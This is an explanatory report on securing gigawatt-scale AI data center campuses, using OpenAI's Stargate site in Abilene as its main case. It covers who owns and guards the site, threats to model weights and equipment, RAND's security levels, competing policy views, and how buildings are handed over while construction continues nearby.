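# Security challenges of gigawatt-scale AI campuses

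## What a gigawatt AI campus is and what must be protected there

A data center is a building full of computers, with the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Companies state its size in electrical power because power limits how many machines it can hold. The International Energy Agency's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* puts a conventional data center at 10 to 25 megawatts (MW). One designed for artificial intelligence (AI) can draw 100 MW or more, which over a year is as much electricity as 100,000 households use. Fortune (2025) reported that, until recently, the biggest sites of the large cloud companies drew at most a few hundred megawatts. AI companies now build at the scale of a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW.

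A site of that size is a campus of several data center buildings on one piece of land, with shared power, cooling, roads and fences. Developers want the machines close together because training a large AI model spreads the work over tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

### The Abilene campus

One of the best documented of these sites is in northern Abilene, a small Texas city nearly 200 miles west of Dallas. It is the first campus of Stargate, a $500 billion building program by OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The builder, Crusoe (2025), announced eight buildings with a total of about 4 million square feet of floor space and 1.2 GW of power. Building 1 alone is 484,960 square feet, or about 11 acres, according to a filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (2024).

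Published figures for the area of the campus range from just over 800 to 1,400 acres. The city annexed "over 800 acres" for it in 2021, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Lancium's Clean Campus through Crusoe's 998,000 Square Foot Data Center Project* (2024), but Crusoe at first leased only about 90 of those acres, for the first two buildings. Bloomberg News (2025) saw city documents that set aside about 875 acres for data centers, roughly the area of Central Park in New York. Oracle (2025) placed the eight buildings on 1,100 acres. Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, gave 1,400 acres after an interview with the landowner's chief executive. Part of the increase probably comes from land bought in 2025, which the industry directory Baxtel, in its entry *Lancium*, lists as the site of two more buildings for Microsoft. If so, 875 acres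 would be the original Stargate tract and 1,400 the whole estate, but Oracle's 1,100 matches neither.

The 1.2 GW figure covers everything the campus draws, including cooling and lighting. The research group Epoch AI, which works from satellite images, filings and company statements, estimates that the servers alone draw 824 MW (the "IT power"). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the computing capacity at the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100s, an older AI chip used as a common unit, and the capital cost at $31.2 billion. That cost is best read as an order of magnitude, since TechSpot reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on chips for Abilene alone. Epoch AI estimated that all eight buildings were working by November 1, 2026; Oracle had confirmed six of them in September.

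The campus gets electricity from the Texas grid, through on-site substations, and from a gas plant on the grounds. Crusoe described the gas turbines as backup, and Oracle wrote that the plant would "ultimately" have that role. In April 2026, however, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) described the supply as a mix of grid power and on-site gas. At that point, anyone planning the site's protection had to treat the plant as part of the ordinary supply.

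Thousands of people also work on the campus, and few of them will stay. Crusoe counted about 2,000 workers a day in March 2025, and Oracle counted more than 6,400 that September. In *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, Souders (2026), a senior vice president at Oracle, wrote that the number had reached as many as 9,000 by June 2026. Bloomberg News found that the agreement with the city guaranteed only 57 permanent jobs, though Oracle expects nearly 1,700 across the campus and its nearby expansion.

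Some planned campuses are larger than Abilene. Just across the county line, in Shackelford County, the developer Vantage is building a ten-building campus that will draw about 2 GW by Epoch's estimate. (Oracle puts the site at 700 acres and Epoch at 1,200.) Gas engines will supply it through behind-the-meter generation, meaning power made on the customer's side of the utility meter for the site's own use. A Stargate campus planned for Doña Ana County, New Mexico, would have four buildings, 2.2 GW and its own gas plants, while the Stargate campuses in Wisconsin and Michigan will rely on the grid. On-site power stations are therefore common at this scale but not universal. All campuses of this size do need a large construction workforce. Oracle (2026) expects about 4,000 construction jobs each in New Mexico and Wisconsin, and 5,000 in Shackelford County.

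### Who is responsible for what

Four companies share the Abilene campus. Lancium, an energy company, owns the land and builds the power connection (Development Corporation of Abilene, 2025). Crusoe leases land from Lancium, builds the data centers, and leases them to Oracle. Oracle owns the chips and runs them for OpenAI, which owns no real estate there, according to Baxtel's entry *OpenAI*. Contractors and equipment makers work under each company. Next door, Crusoe is constructing two buildings for Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that both will be running by late 2027.

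This chain matters because the company with the most to lose from a stolen model does not own the perimeter around it. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on physical security, notes in *Protecting your physical perimeter and buildings* that most owners of data are not responsible for the perimeter, the site or the building. It tells them to ask the operator which threats its measures were designed against and whether those match their own list. A customer who rents space in an ordinary data center can ask one firm, but OpenAI has to go through Oracle to reach Crusoe and Lancium. A security measure that none of the contracts mentions may be nobody's responsibility.

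Data Center Dynamics reported that Oracle advertised for a physical security manager at Abilene in 2025, so Oracle presumably guards at least the space it leases. The announcements by Crusoe, Oracle and the city's development corporation name no party in charge of security for the whole site. Dividing the work can be effective, since each company may know its own part better than a single owner would. But someone has to be responsible for security where the companies' areas overlap, such as on a road that Lancium owns and Crusoe's subcontractors use to reach a building full of Oracle's servers.

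### What can be lost

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. They are an attractive target, according to the American research institute RAND (2024), because making them takes vast computing power, data and expertise. RAND cites training costs of about $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Using a stolen copy takes only some knowledge of the model's structure and enough computers to run it, and the thief can ignore every restriction the developer imposed. Some developers have also kept weights on researchers' own machines, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, expects them to keep weights only inside data centers. That would be safer overall, but it would put more of the burden of protecting them on the data center. RAND's *Securing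 AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds that the know-how behind a model also needs protection, and that a spy might pick it up from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

Epoch estimates that one finished building at Abilene represents about $3.9 billion, most of it presumably in chips and other hardware that a fire or a flood of coolant could ruin.

A campus can lose running time without anyone touching a server. Chips at this density overheat quickly if cooling stops, and both cooling and power depend on operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as turbines, pumps, breakers and chillers. The damage can also last. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Six months later, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon's cloud division announced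 that it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and the Bahrain region was in effect offline. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) treated the outage as a test of the region's AI ambitions. Customers of general cloud sites like these can in principle back them up elsewhere, but a campus with a million chips' worth of computing has few substitutes.

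Most writing on AI security puts people's lives last, but it shouldn't. Thousands of people at Abilene have worked near high-voltage equipment, gas turbines and heavy machinery. Responding to a press report that alleged poor conditions, Souders reports no work-related deaths and an injury rate about 2.5 times lower than the industry benchmark. An attack on the power plant or a badly handled evacuation would endanger these workers before it harmed any model.

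### Who might cause the loss

Thieves want things they can sell, and a building site has copper, tools and vehicles as well as chips. Protesters want attention or delay. In a March 2026 Gallup survey cited by AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, 71% of American adults opposed AI data centers in their area. Most opposition of this kind is expressed at hearings and in elections, so the figure should not be treated as an estimate of potential intruders.

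An insider is a person who misuses legitimate access out of anger, for money or under pressure. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", in which an outside organization gets its own person hired. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on many points but broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Criminal groups have money and skill, and usually attack over the network. States can patiently use all of these methods at once. The Gulf strikes showed that a state at war may also destroy the building. NPSA had rated disruptive attacks as less likely than attempts to steal or corrupt data. That ranking is still reasonable for a site in Texas in peacetime, but it no longer holds everywhere.

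### RAND's security levels

RAND turned this range of attackers into a scale, which much of the field now uses. Its researchers interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government, collected 38 ways of stealing model weights, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. They defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on the strongest attacker a system at that level should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

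| Level | Attacker it should stop | Physical measures at the data center |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The ordinary protection of a cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Guards, entry only with authorization, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, insiders | Guards or locks at all times, regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
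| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | More guards, a full record of all access, no personal devices near the weights |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | Supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous device inspections, most communication disabled in hardware |

SL2 does not account for insiders, so a campus with thousands of temporary workers inside the fence seems to need at least SL3 if its servers hold weights worth stealing. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, but others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to specify SL5's requirements for data centers.

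The scale measures only protection against the theft of weights. RAND expressly excluded attacks that stop a system from working, so an operator could reach SL4 and still have the whole site shut down for a month by an attack on its chillers.

### From the fence to the server rack

Physical protection normally comes in rings, so that an intruder who gets through one meets another and guards have more time to respond. The outermost ring is the perimeter, with its fence, gates, cameras and vehicle barriers. The second is the building, with its walls and controlled doors. The third is the data hall, the room that holds the servers, and the locked racks or cages inside it form the last.

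In a meet-me room, where outside telecom companies' cables join the site's network, NPSA advises operators to limit entry strictly, search people on the way in and out, and protect the racks. It also recommends destroying retired equipment, since a discarded drive may still hold data. NPSA's *Data hall risks for owners* makes the operator responsible for the hall and lets customers add their own protections, which matter most where unrelated customers share a hall. Sharing is less of a concern at Abilene, where a whole building serves one user. Because a fence can't stop a person with a valid badge, the contents of the British guidance *Data Centre Security* also list ownership, staff, suppliers and cyberattack as separate risks.

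### What scale changes

These rings are not new, but the outer ones enclose far more on a gigawatt campus. A square site of 875 acres has a perimeter of about 7.5 kilometers, and one of 1,400 acres about 9.5. Because the perimeter grows more slowly than the area, guarding the fence is easier than tracking what happens across several square kilometers of roads, storage yards and half-finished buildings.

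Headcount rises even more steeply than area. Microsoft employed 325 people across all its data centers in Texas, according to a company report cited by Bloomberg News. Abilene has had up to 9,000 people on one site, most of them employed by contractors and many there for a single phase of the work. Very few could reach the model weights through a computer, but they have a reason to be on the grounds, and guards have to distinguish them from someone who only looks like a worker.

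The operator of a gigawatt campus with its own power plant needs the defenses of a power company as well as those of a computer company. A conventional data center keeps diesel generators for emergencies, while the Abilene campus has a gas-fired power plant and large substations, and the Shackelford County campus will depend entirely on its own engines for power.

Epoch estimates that it takes about 16 months to go from clearing the land to a working building. Lancium's chief executive told Robb that the company could deliver about 1 GW a year and hoped to reach 1 GW a quarter, while customers were pressing for 1 GW a week across the industry. NPSA warns that mistakes made during design and construction can weaken the finished data center's security, and at this pace a builder may repeat a mistake in several more buildings before anyone notices it in the first.

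## Four views of how these campuses should be secured

Until recently, protecting a data center was mostly its operator's concern. Kleyman (2026), writing for the trade association AFCOM, recalls that many operators saw physical security as a mature function, important but not always strategic. The issue drew public attention after drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf and someone fired on the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a local data center, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Engineers, think tanks, lawyers and police columnists now publish competing advice. Most of it rests on one of four views, though several authors hold parts of more than one.

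### Build now and strengthen later

People who want to build first point to the race against China. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in 2025 that China had connected more than 400 GW of new power in a year, while the United States had added several dozen. On this view, if computing power decides which country leads in AI, spending a year redesigning a campus for security helps China. A well-guarded project could take so long that China ends up with the strongest models.

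Federal policy already leans this way. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for AI data centers that need more than 100 MW, according to Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). His administration released its national strategy, the AI Action Plan, the same month. In *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, Lee (2025) objects that the plan opens federal land to data centers without security conditions and calls for high-security standards only at sites that serve the military or the intelligence agencies. All other sites get commercial security by default, so the view is more a working assumption than a doctrine. Anthropic, for one, argued for faster permits without asking for weaker protection.

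Owners also have their own reasons to guard a campus. Lee favors regulation but accepts that companies fear outages and damage to their reputations, and cites a five-hour failure in 2021 that cost Amazon's cloud division $34 million in revenue. The billions of dollars invested in each building at Abilene also give an owner a strong reason to secure the site. The Security Industry Association (2026), whose members sell cameras, locks and similar equipment, published principles for data centers in July as the basis for more detailed best practices.

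The most technical argument for building now is that controls at the server matter more than controls at the fence, because a thief can try to copy model weights over the network from another continent. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should work on. Confidential computing, which uses protected areas of the hardware to shield a model even while it is running, came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. Fences, guards and buildings were not in the top ten. However, the respondents were ranking priorities for AI security in general, and might have answered differently about a campus with many construction workers on site.

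The case for securing servers first is good against remote theft but much weaker against sabotage. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats that their confidential computing is meant to stop. Only walls, locks and guards therefore keep an intruder from tampering with the hardware. Encryption also doesn't protect equipment such as turbines and chillers.

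### Design against states before breaking ground

Some people want campuses designed from the start to withstand state attackers. They argue that an owner can hire more guards or add cameras later, but other protections cannot wait until a campus is finished. They measure security by RAND's security levels, and a nonprofit group called the SL5 Task Force has worked since March 2025 on how to reach the highest one. Its participants include AI lab executives, national security leaders, data center operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to its draft standard, though the task force notes that contributing does not mean endorsing.

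The task force has in mind an attacker that could put the equivalent of 1,000 experts on one operation for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. Few commercial secrets would justify that effort. The task force expects states to make it once a lab comes close to automating AI research, because the lab's model could then speed up the development of its own successors. A rival would have reason to steal such a model or wreck the site where it runs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) starts from a similar premise. It treats frontier AI data centers as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place, and it says their owners have to expect threats from capable states and sophisticated insiders.

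Some of the defenses have to be built into the building itself. Working computers give off radio signals and draw power in patterns that an eavesdropper can sometimes use to recover secret information. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, describe a live demonstration in which the attacker reconstructed the structure of a small AI model from its hardware's power use alone. The task force wants rooms that hold protected models to follow the construction rules that American intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive material. Under those rules, the walls, floor and ceiling form one unbroken enclosure with radio shielding, windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and no pipe or cable may leave a gap. A builder can do all this before the servers arrive, but doing it afterward would presumably mean emptying the hall.

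Chips take even longer to change than buildings. The task force warns that hardware security features take years to develop, so a lab has to press its supplier for them while the next chip is still being designed. Harris and Harris make the same point about transformers and other heavy equipment. Chinese firms make many of the components, buyers wait years for some of them, and an operator that discovers a hidden weakness in a delivered part cannot simply order another.

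Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security, interviewed more than 100 specialists and visited a working AI data center with former special forces operators in November 2024. One operator described an attack that would cost less than $20,000 on the facility, which the Harrises value at $2 billion. The site's own head of security thought recovery would take at least six months. The Harrises conclude that security "can't be bolted on later".

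Their evidence supports only part of that conclusion. The published version has long redactions, so outsiders cannot check how the attack would work. More importantly, one of the operators said that simple, cheap add-ons would block the lowest-cost versions of the attack, which supports the build-first view. Harris and Harris also want the government to help pay for experimental retrofits. The argument for early design is convincing for shielding, chips and the sourcing of heavy equipment, but less convincing as a general rule.

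In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) borrow a method from safety engineering for deciding what belongs in the early design. Analysts start with the losses an owner cannot accept and work back to the decisions that would allow them. Security teams more often start with a list of threats and check a design that someone else has already chosen. Comer and Young want to settle early, among other choices, how material moves through the site and how many people need to be present. On a campus with thousands of builders, both depend on where the roads, gates and storage yards go.

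### Let the state set a floor and share the defense

Supporters of a larger state role doubt that self-interest will lead owners to secure their campuses well enough. An operator loses revenue in an outage, but it does not pay for all the disruption elsewhere. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) bases its case on this difference. Government agencies, banks, hospitals and utilities increasingly use AI systems to manage their work, so the failure of one data center could spread to services whose users have never heard of it.

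The American Security Project wants federal minimum standards for cyber and physical security, with stricter cybersecurity rules for larger sites and more sensitive work. It would also make AI data centers the country's 17th critical infrastructure sector and have a permanent body coordinate the agencies responsible for water, energy, communications and data centers. This coordination matters because a data center shares the weaknesses of the utilities it depends on, and its owner cannot fix those alone. Chinese hackers, for example, spent ten months inside a small Massachusetts utility that supplies both electricity and water.

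Mandatory incident reporting may be the most useful item on the list. The American Security Project notes that operators rarely report physical intrusions because no general rule requires them to. Without those reports, the debate over whether to trust commercial security rests on a handful of known cases.

Lee would combine rules with incentives. Operators with weak security would face significant fines, while those that meet strong requirements would get tax breaks or access to federal land. An order that President Biden signed in January 2025 set a precedent by requiring companies to submit security proposals if they wanted to build on federal land, but President Trump revoked it that July. Lee also expects investors and customers to flock to compliant data centers once a standard exists, but offers no evidence for this. Buyers who are short of computing power may take whatever is available.

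Harris and Harris give another reason for a common minimum standard. They found that a data center's security requirements usually come from its customers' contracts, so protection varies with what each customer requests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, began to address this in July 2026 by publishing a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which compares the threats to AI data centers with existing protections and proposes basic measures. The law firm Wiley explains in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the draft carries out the AI Action Plan's call for high-security standards. However, NIST guidance binds private companies only if a law or contract adopts it.

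Security standards do not protect a campus from missiles. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out in *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* that technology companies have guards and intelligence analysts but no armies or air defenses. Writing after the Gulf strikes, she wants the United States to declare that it will treat an attack on its critical companies' assets as an attack on the country, and to respond with decisive force the first time that declaration is tested. She also wants the government to share intelligence faster and to consider acting as a backup insurer where private policies exclude war. Her colleague Rajic (2026), in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, likewise urges policymakers to consider protecting the buildings behind everyday digital services.

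The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets first in importance, ahead of every technical measure, and public-private partnerships sixth. Some members of the research team disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and could profit from such partnerships. Deterrence works only on attackers the government can identify and punish, such as Iran, so it doesn't protect against an angry contractor.

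In the United States, the first government officer to arrive is usually a sheriff's deputy. Goldenberg (2026), in *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, argues that police chiefs and sheriffs need a part in the planning, and that the industry should help them train and prepare for emergencies. His proposal is more modest than Harding's, but it may be more urgent for a campus outside a city the size of Abilene. Neither the American Security Project nor CSIS asks for federal guards at campus gates.

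### Limit secrecy and special powers

Security measures also limit what people outside a campus can learn and do. Neighbors want to know what will burn gas and use water near their homes. Journalists want records. Drone pilots want to keep flying in airspace that could be closed to most of them under a rule the aviation regulator proposed in May 2026. Arms-control researchers want some way to check what a campus is doing. Each of these groups can fairly ask anyone who seeks secrecy or special powers to show which threat the measure would stop.

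*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) develops the arms-control argument furthest. Training the largest models takes enormous, expensive sites that are hard to hide. Many steps in making the chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, while each of the sensitive goods under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Governments could therefore track frontier AI much as they track nuclear material, first at home and later through an international agency.

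The checks would become stricter over time. Companies would begin by reporting their large data centers and planned training runs. Auditors could then send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was doing. On-site inspections would follow, to verify the reports and check the hardware for tampering. All this depends on big, recognizable sites, and Belfield concedes that the case would weaken if developers learned to spread training over many smaller ones.

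Abilene shows why journalists have a case for access to campus records. Reporters read the city's agreement, so residents can know how few permanent jobs it guarantees, and Oracle published its injury figures in response to a press report. Neither fact would help an attacker much. If operators could withhold such records by calling them security-sensitive, they would control what voters learn about jobs and safety. Other records are harder to judge, because neighbors and saboteurs can both learn from a permit where the turbines will stand.

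Disagreement over special powers is sharper. To speed up construction, Anthropic proposed leasing federal land to developers so that they could avoid state and local zoning. Harris and Harris would exempt secure AI sites from federal environmental review and limit the delays that lawsuits can cause. President Trump has already used an emergency industrial law, the Defense Production Act, under which he issued two determinations in April 2026, one for grid infrastructure and one for large energy projects (Sofi 2026, *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*). Removing zoning hearings, environmental reviews and lawsuits in the name of security would also take away peaceful ways for neighbors to object, a loss that security budgets don't record.

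Harris and Harris answer that Chinese entities secretly fund some of the environmental lawsuits. They cite unnamed former counterintelligence and special operations personnel, and accept that the groups involved generally don't know where the money comes from. Even if they are right about some cases, a court can still judge whether a plant breaks the law. Local opposition is also common enough to explain such lawsuits without foreign funding.

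### Where the views fit together

Building fast and designing for state attackers conflict less than the slogans for each view suggest. The SL5 Task Force aims to give labs the option of running at SL5, as co-leader Lisa Thiergart also described in her 2025 talk *Security*. It does not ask them to do so today. The draft standard sets the target at 2028 or 2029, with labs able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A developer could build quickly, settle the few things that can't be changed later at the start, and add the rest when the threat justifies it.

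The draft also allows ordinary rooms in the same facility as shielded ones, as long as no network connects them to protected information. A campus like Abilene might then need one hardened building instead of eight, though the saving would shrink if a single training run spread the weights across all eight buildings. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to developers, recommends a similarly gradual approach, with practical steps at every stage of a project.

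The American Security Project wants more data centers, and faster permits for the power they need, so that other sites can take over when one fails. This redundancy helps against sabotage but does little to prevent theft, and each extra site that holds a copy of the model weights gives thieves another target.

Government standards and early design depend on each other. The task force leaves open whether private employers can vet staff well enough for SL5 without the government's help, while Harris and Harris want intelligence agencies involved from the first drawings. The people concerned are already working together. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop (NIST, 2026) lists Thiergart on SL5, RAND's Jair Aguirre on a standard for SL3, and Bennett Tomlinson on a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, all in one session. Tomlinson had written the Foundation for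 American Innovation's paper five months earlier and also co-wrote the NIST draft. If the SL3 and SL5 standards both mature, a regulator could require SL3 widely and keep SL5 for the few sites that need it.

A campus can also have strong security and still be open to outside scrutiny. Radio shielding hides what the chips are doing, but a satellite can still photograph the building. The SL5 draft lets people without the highest clearance enter protected rooms under constant escort, so an inspector could in principle go in. Belfield wants stricter physical and personnel security alongside inspections, and Harris and Harris call for strong oversight of any national AI project. Both would admit only accountable outsiders, but they disagree about how much an ordinary resident should be able to see or stop.

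A campus still has only one construction schedule and one budget, and somebody has to decide how to spend them. The four views part on eight questions:

1. Should a company run valuable models in one building while thousands of people are still constructing the next?
2. How closely should employers check construction and operations workers, and can they do it without the government's help?
3. How much protection does a fence several kilometers long add if the buildings and servers have strong defenses of their own?
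4. Who may stop a drone over a campus, and how much airspace should lawful pilots give up?
5. Should an on-site power plant that serves a single campus meet the same cybersecurity rules as one that serves the public?
6. Which permits, filings and satellite images should stay public when attackers can study them too?
7. Should the federal government treat AI data centers as critical infrastructure, and what should it then require of their owners and do to protect them?
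8. How much delay is better security worth, and who should pay for it?

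## Running AI servers beside an active construction site

A company that opens a campus one building at a time can run servers in the first building while crews are still laying foundations for the last. The industry calls this phased commissioning, where commissioning means the tests a new building must pass before it enters service. During construction, thousands of people have a legitimate reason to be within walking distance of servers they should never reach. Whether the company should run valuable models during this period depends largely on whether it can keep its live buildings separate from the unfinished ones.

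### Thirteen months at Abilene

Outsiders can date most of the stages at Abilene. The dates below come mainly from Epoch AI, but the start date of the second phase comes from *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings* (Raffetto, 2025).

| Date | Event | Live buildings |
|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2024 | Crews start clearing land for Buildings 1 and 2 | 0 |
| March 2025 | Crusoe starts work on six more buildings | 0 |
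| June 2025 | Oracle delivers the first server racks | 0 |
| September 26, 2025 | Building 1 is fully operational | 1 |
| December 24, 2025 | Building 2 follows | 2 |
| May 23, 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 follow (estimate) | 4 |
| September 10, 2026 | Oracle confirms delivery of six buildings | 6 |
| November 1, 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 follow (estimate) | 8 |

By this count, live and unfinished buildings shared the campus for a little over 13 months, but both the start and end dates are uncertain. On September 30, 2025, Crusoe (2025) announced that the "first phase" was running, which could include Building 2. Epoch AI thinks only Building 1 was ready, because trucks and construction equipment were still around Building 2. The end date is less certain, because Epoch AI assumed that Building 8 would take the same seven months that Building 3 had taken from a similar stage. In March 2026, Crusoe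 (2026) expected to finish by the end of the year, which would extend the overlap to as much as 15 months.

There was something to steal or damage well before September 2025. The first racks arrived in June, about three months before the interior work in Building 1 was finished, so for a while construction crews were working in the same building as the servers. In September, Crusoe said that early training was already under way, but not when it had begun. Companies call a building live, energized, delivered or operational at different moments, and outsiders can't tell from any of these terms when the first model weights arrived.

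Crusoe planned to run servers in the first buildings while it was still constructing the others. According to *Stargate's First AI Data Center in Texas* (Abdullahi, 2025), it originally meant to open the first two buildings in the first half of 2025 and the other six by mid-2026. Both dates slipped, but the overlap stayed at about a year. Crusoe's chief executive told reporters that the company was aiming to build faster than anyone had built a data center of 100 MW or more. Waiting for the last building would have left the first one idle for over 13 months.

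Construction next door will go on for longer. In March 2026, crews were already clearing land for Microsoft's two buildings, which come with a 900 MW power plant, and Crusoe expected to energize the first building in mid-2027. By then, OpenAI's first live building will have had construction around or beside it for about 21 months, and Microsoft's second building may take longer. Microsoft's site should be easier to keep separate, because its builders have no work in OpenAI's buildings and the boundary between the two projects can stay fixed.

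Other campuses face a longer overlap between construction and operation. Vantage planned to hand over the first of its ten buildings in Shackelford County in late 2026, and Epoch AI expects the last at the end of 2028.

### How a building changes hands

Neither Crusoe nor Oracle explains in its announcements how a building passes from the builders to the operator. The steps can reasonably be inferred from the nature of the work, although they often overlap and companies may take some in a different order.

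The builder first puts up a temporary fence between the nearly finished building and the rest of the site, and gives the building its own gate so that guards can check fewer people against a shorter list. Anyone who still has work to do inside continues to enter through that gate.

Installers then bring in the servers, ideally after the builders have left. At Abilene, the builders were still there. A company in that position can hand over a building one room at a time. A state filing for Building 2, which Epoch AI cites, covers four data halls and an office area, so guards could in principle close one hall while electricians finished the next.

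Testing crews are the hardest people to keep on one side of the fence between the construction site and the live buildings, because some of the equipment they test may serve both. They cut the power on purpose to see whether the backup takes over, run pumps and chillers at full load, and check that alarms reach the control room. They often connect laptops directly to the controls. An operator can limit their access to set hours, escort them on the live side, and schedule any test of shared power for a time when the live buildings can tolerate an interruption.

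Once the tests are over, the operator changes the construction locks and cancels the builders' badges. Glenn Lemke of the security company Pavion told a 2026 industry panel that one operational risk is a badge that stays active after its holder has finished, according to Locksmith Ledger's *Growing Opportunities in Data Center Security* (2026). This is an easy mistake to make because an electrician may finish in Building 3 on Friday and start in Building 7 on Monday, and the operator then has to remove one building from the badge and leave the other. Letting every badge expire at the end of a phase unless a named manager renews it is safer than relying on someone to cancel it.

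Operators also have to remove the builders' temporary network equipment, including wireless links for site offices, cameras in storage yards, and modems that suppliers use to monitor their machines remotely. Any device left behind may connect the finished building to outside networks, bypassing the operator's defenses. A search at the end of construction may miss some devices, so it helps to record each one at installation and cross it off at removal.

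The final inspection compares the building with its drawings, tests the doors and cameras, and looks for unaccounted-for equipment, including devices someone may have hidden during construction. Leaving all of this to the end is a mistake because, as Lemke pointed out, a technician who installs something wrongly once may repeat the error 60 or 70 times. Inspecting the first door of each type as soon as it is installed can prevent this repetition.

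The operator should connect the building to the others only after the inspection. At Abilene, Crusoe designed all eight buildings to work on a single network, so a mistake in the newest building could affect the oldest.

### A boundary that moves

Epoch AI's dates imply at least five handovers at Abilene in 13 months. Each one added part of the construction site to the secure area, and people who had been in a building daily for months lost the right to enter it.

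When only one building is live, it makes sense to fence it off and leave the rest of the site to the builders. By September 2026 six of the eight buildings were live, and it was probably easier to put the fence around the remaining construction. An operator has to move the fences at some point between those stages. A road or parking area used for construction in spring may lead to a live building by autumn, and delivery drivers have to learn the new route.

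Other parts of a campus are hard to divide at all:

- **Roads.** Concrete trucks and server deliveries may have to use the same ones, and so will fire engines in an emergency.
- **Trenches.** Cables and pipes for a new building often run beside those of a live one, and an excavator can cut the wrong cable without anyone intending harm.
- **Cooling.** This seems less entangled at Abilene, where Epoch AI's images show chillers going in building by building.
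- **Power.** When Building 1 went live, five gas turbines were in place and crews were still installing five more. The larger of the two substations was also incomplete. The smaller one could carry the first two buildings, so they did not have to wait for the rest, but the builders were still working on a system that would later supply the whole campus.
- **Control systems.** Each new building adds pumps, breakers and sensors to the screens from which operators watch the site. Connecting them can mean changing software on which the live buildings already depend.

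Most of these problems can arise by accident, and accidents are probably more common than attacks on a busy site, but a campus needs protection against both. Nuclear regulators, who concentrate on accidents, and intelligence agencies, which concentrate on spies, already have written rules for working beside something that must not fail or leak.

### What reactor builders have to do

In March 1975 a fire broke out in the electrical cabling of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant. A public interest group then petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, to make owners shut down a running reactor whenever work on an unfinished reactor beside it could compromise its safety systems. In 1978 the NRC chose a milder rule, which required anyone applying to build a reactor on a site with several units to identify the hazards to the running ones and explain how to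 control those hazards.

NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance on Impact of Construction (under a Combined License)*, issued in final form in 2012, describes what an applicant should submit. The main document is a table that lists, for each construction activity, the hazard, the safety equipment it could affect in the running reactor, and a way to prevent or limit the damage. The applicant also names any restrictions on the construction schedule, describes how the builders will get the operators' authorization before starting risky work, and commits to reviewing the plan regularly as construction progresses. If the builder and the operator are unrelated companies, NRC expects a written agreement between them that also covers security and emergencies.

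The guidance also sets when the boundary between the construction site and the operating plant moves. A new reactor counts as operating from the day the NRC finds that it may run, and the builder of the next reactor must protect the finished one from then on. An AI campus could similarly choose an event that makes a building count as operating, such as the arrival of the first racks, and apply the full protections from that day.

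At the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, such an overlap lasted about 11 years. The plant's first two reactors have run since 1987 and 1989 on a 3,100-acre site, according to Georgia Power's *About Plant Vogtle* (2017). Construction of Units 3 and 4 began beside them in 2013. Unit 3 entered service in July 2023 and Unit 4 in April 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant*, so Unit 3 ran beside the unfinished Unit 4 for nine months.

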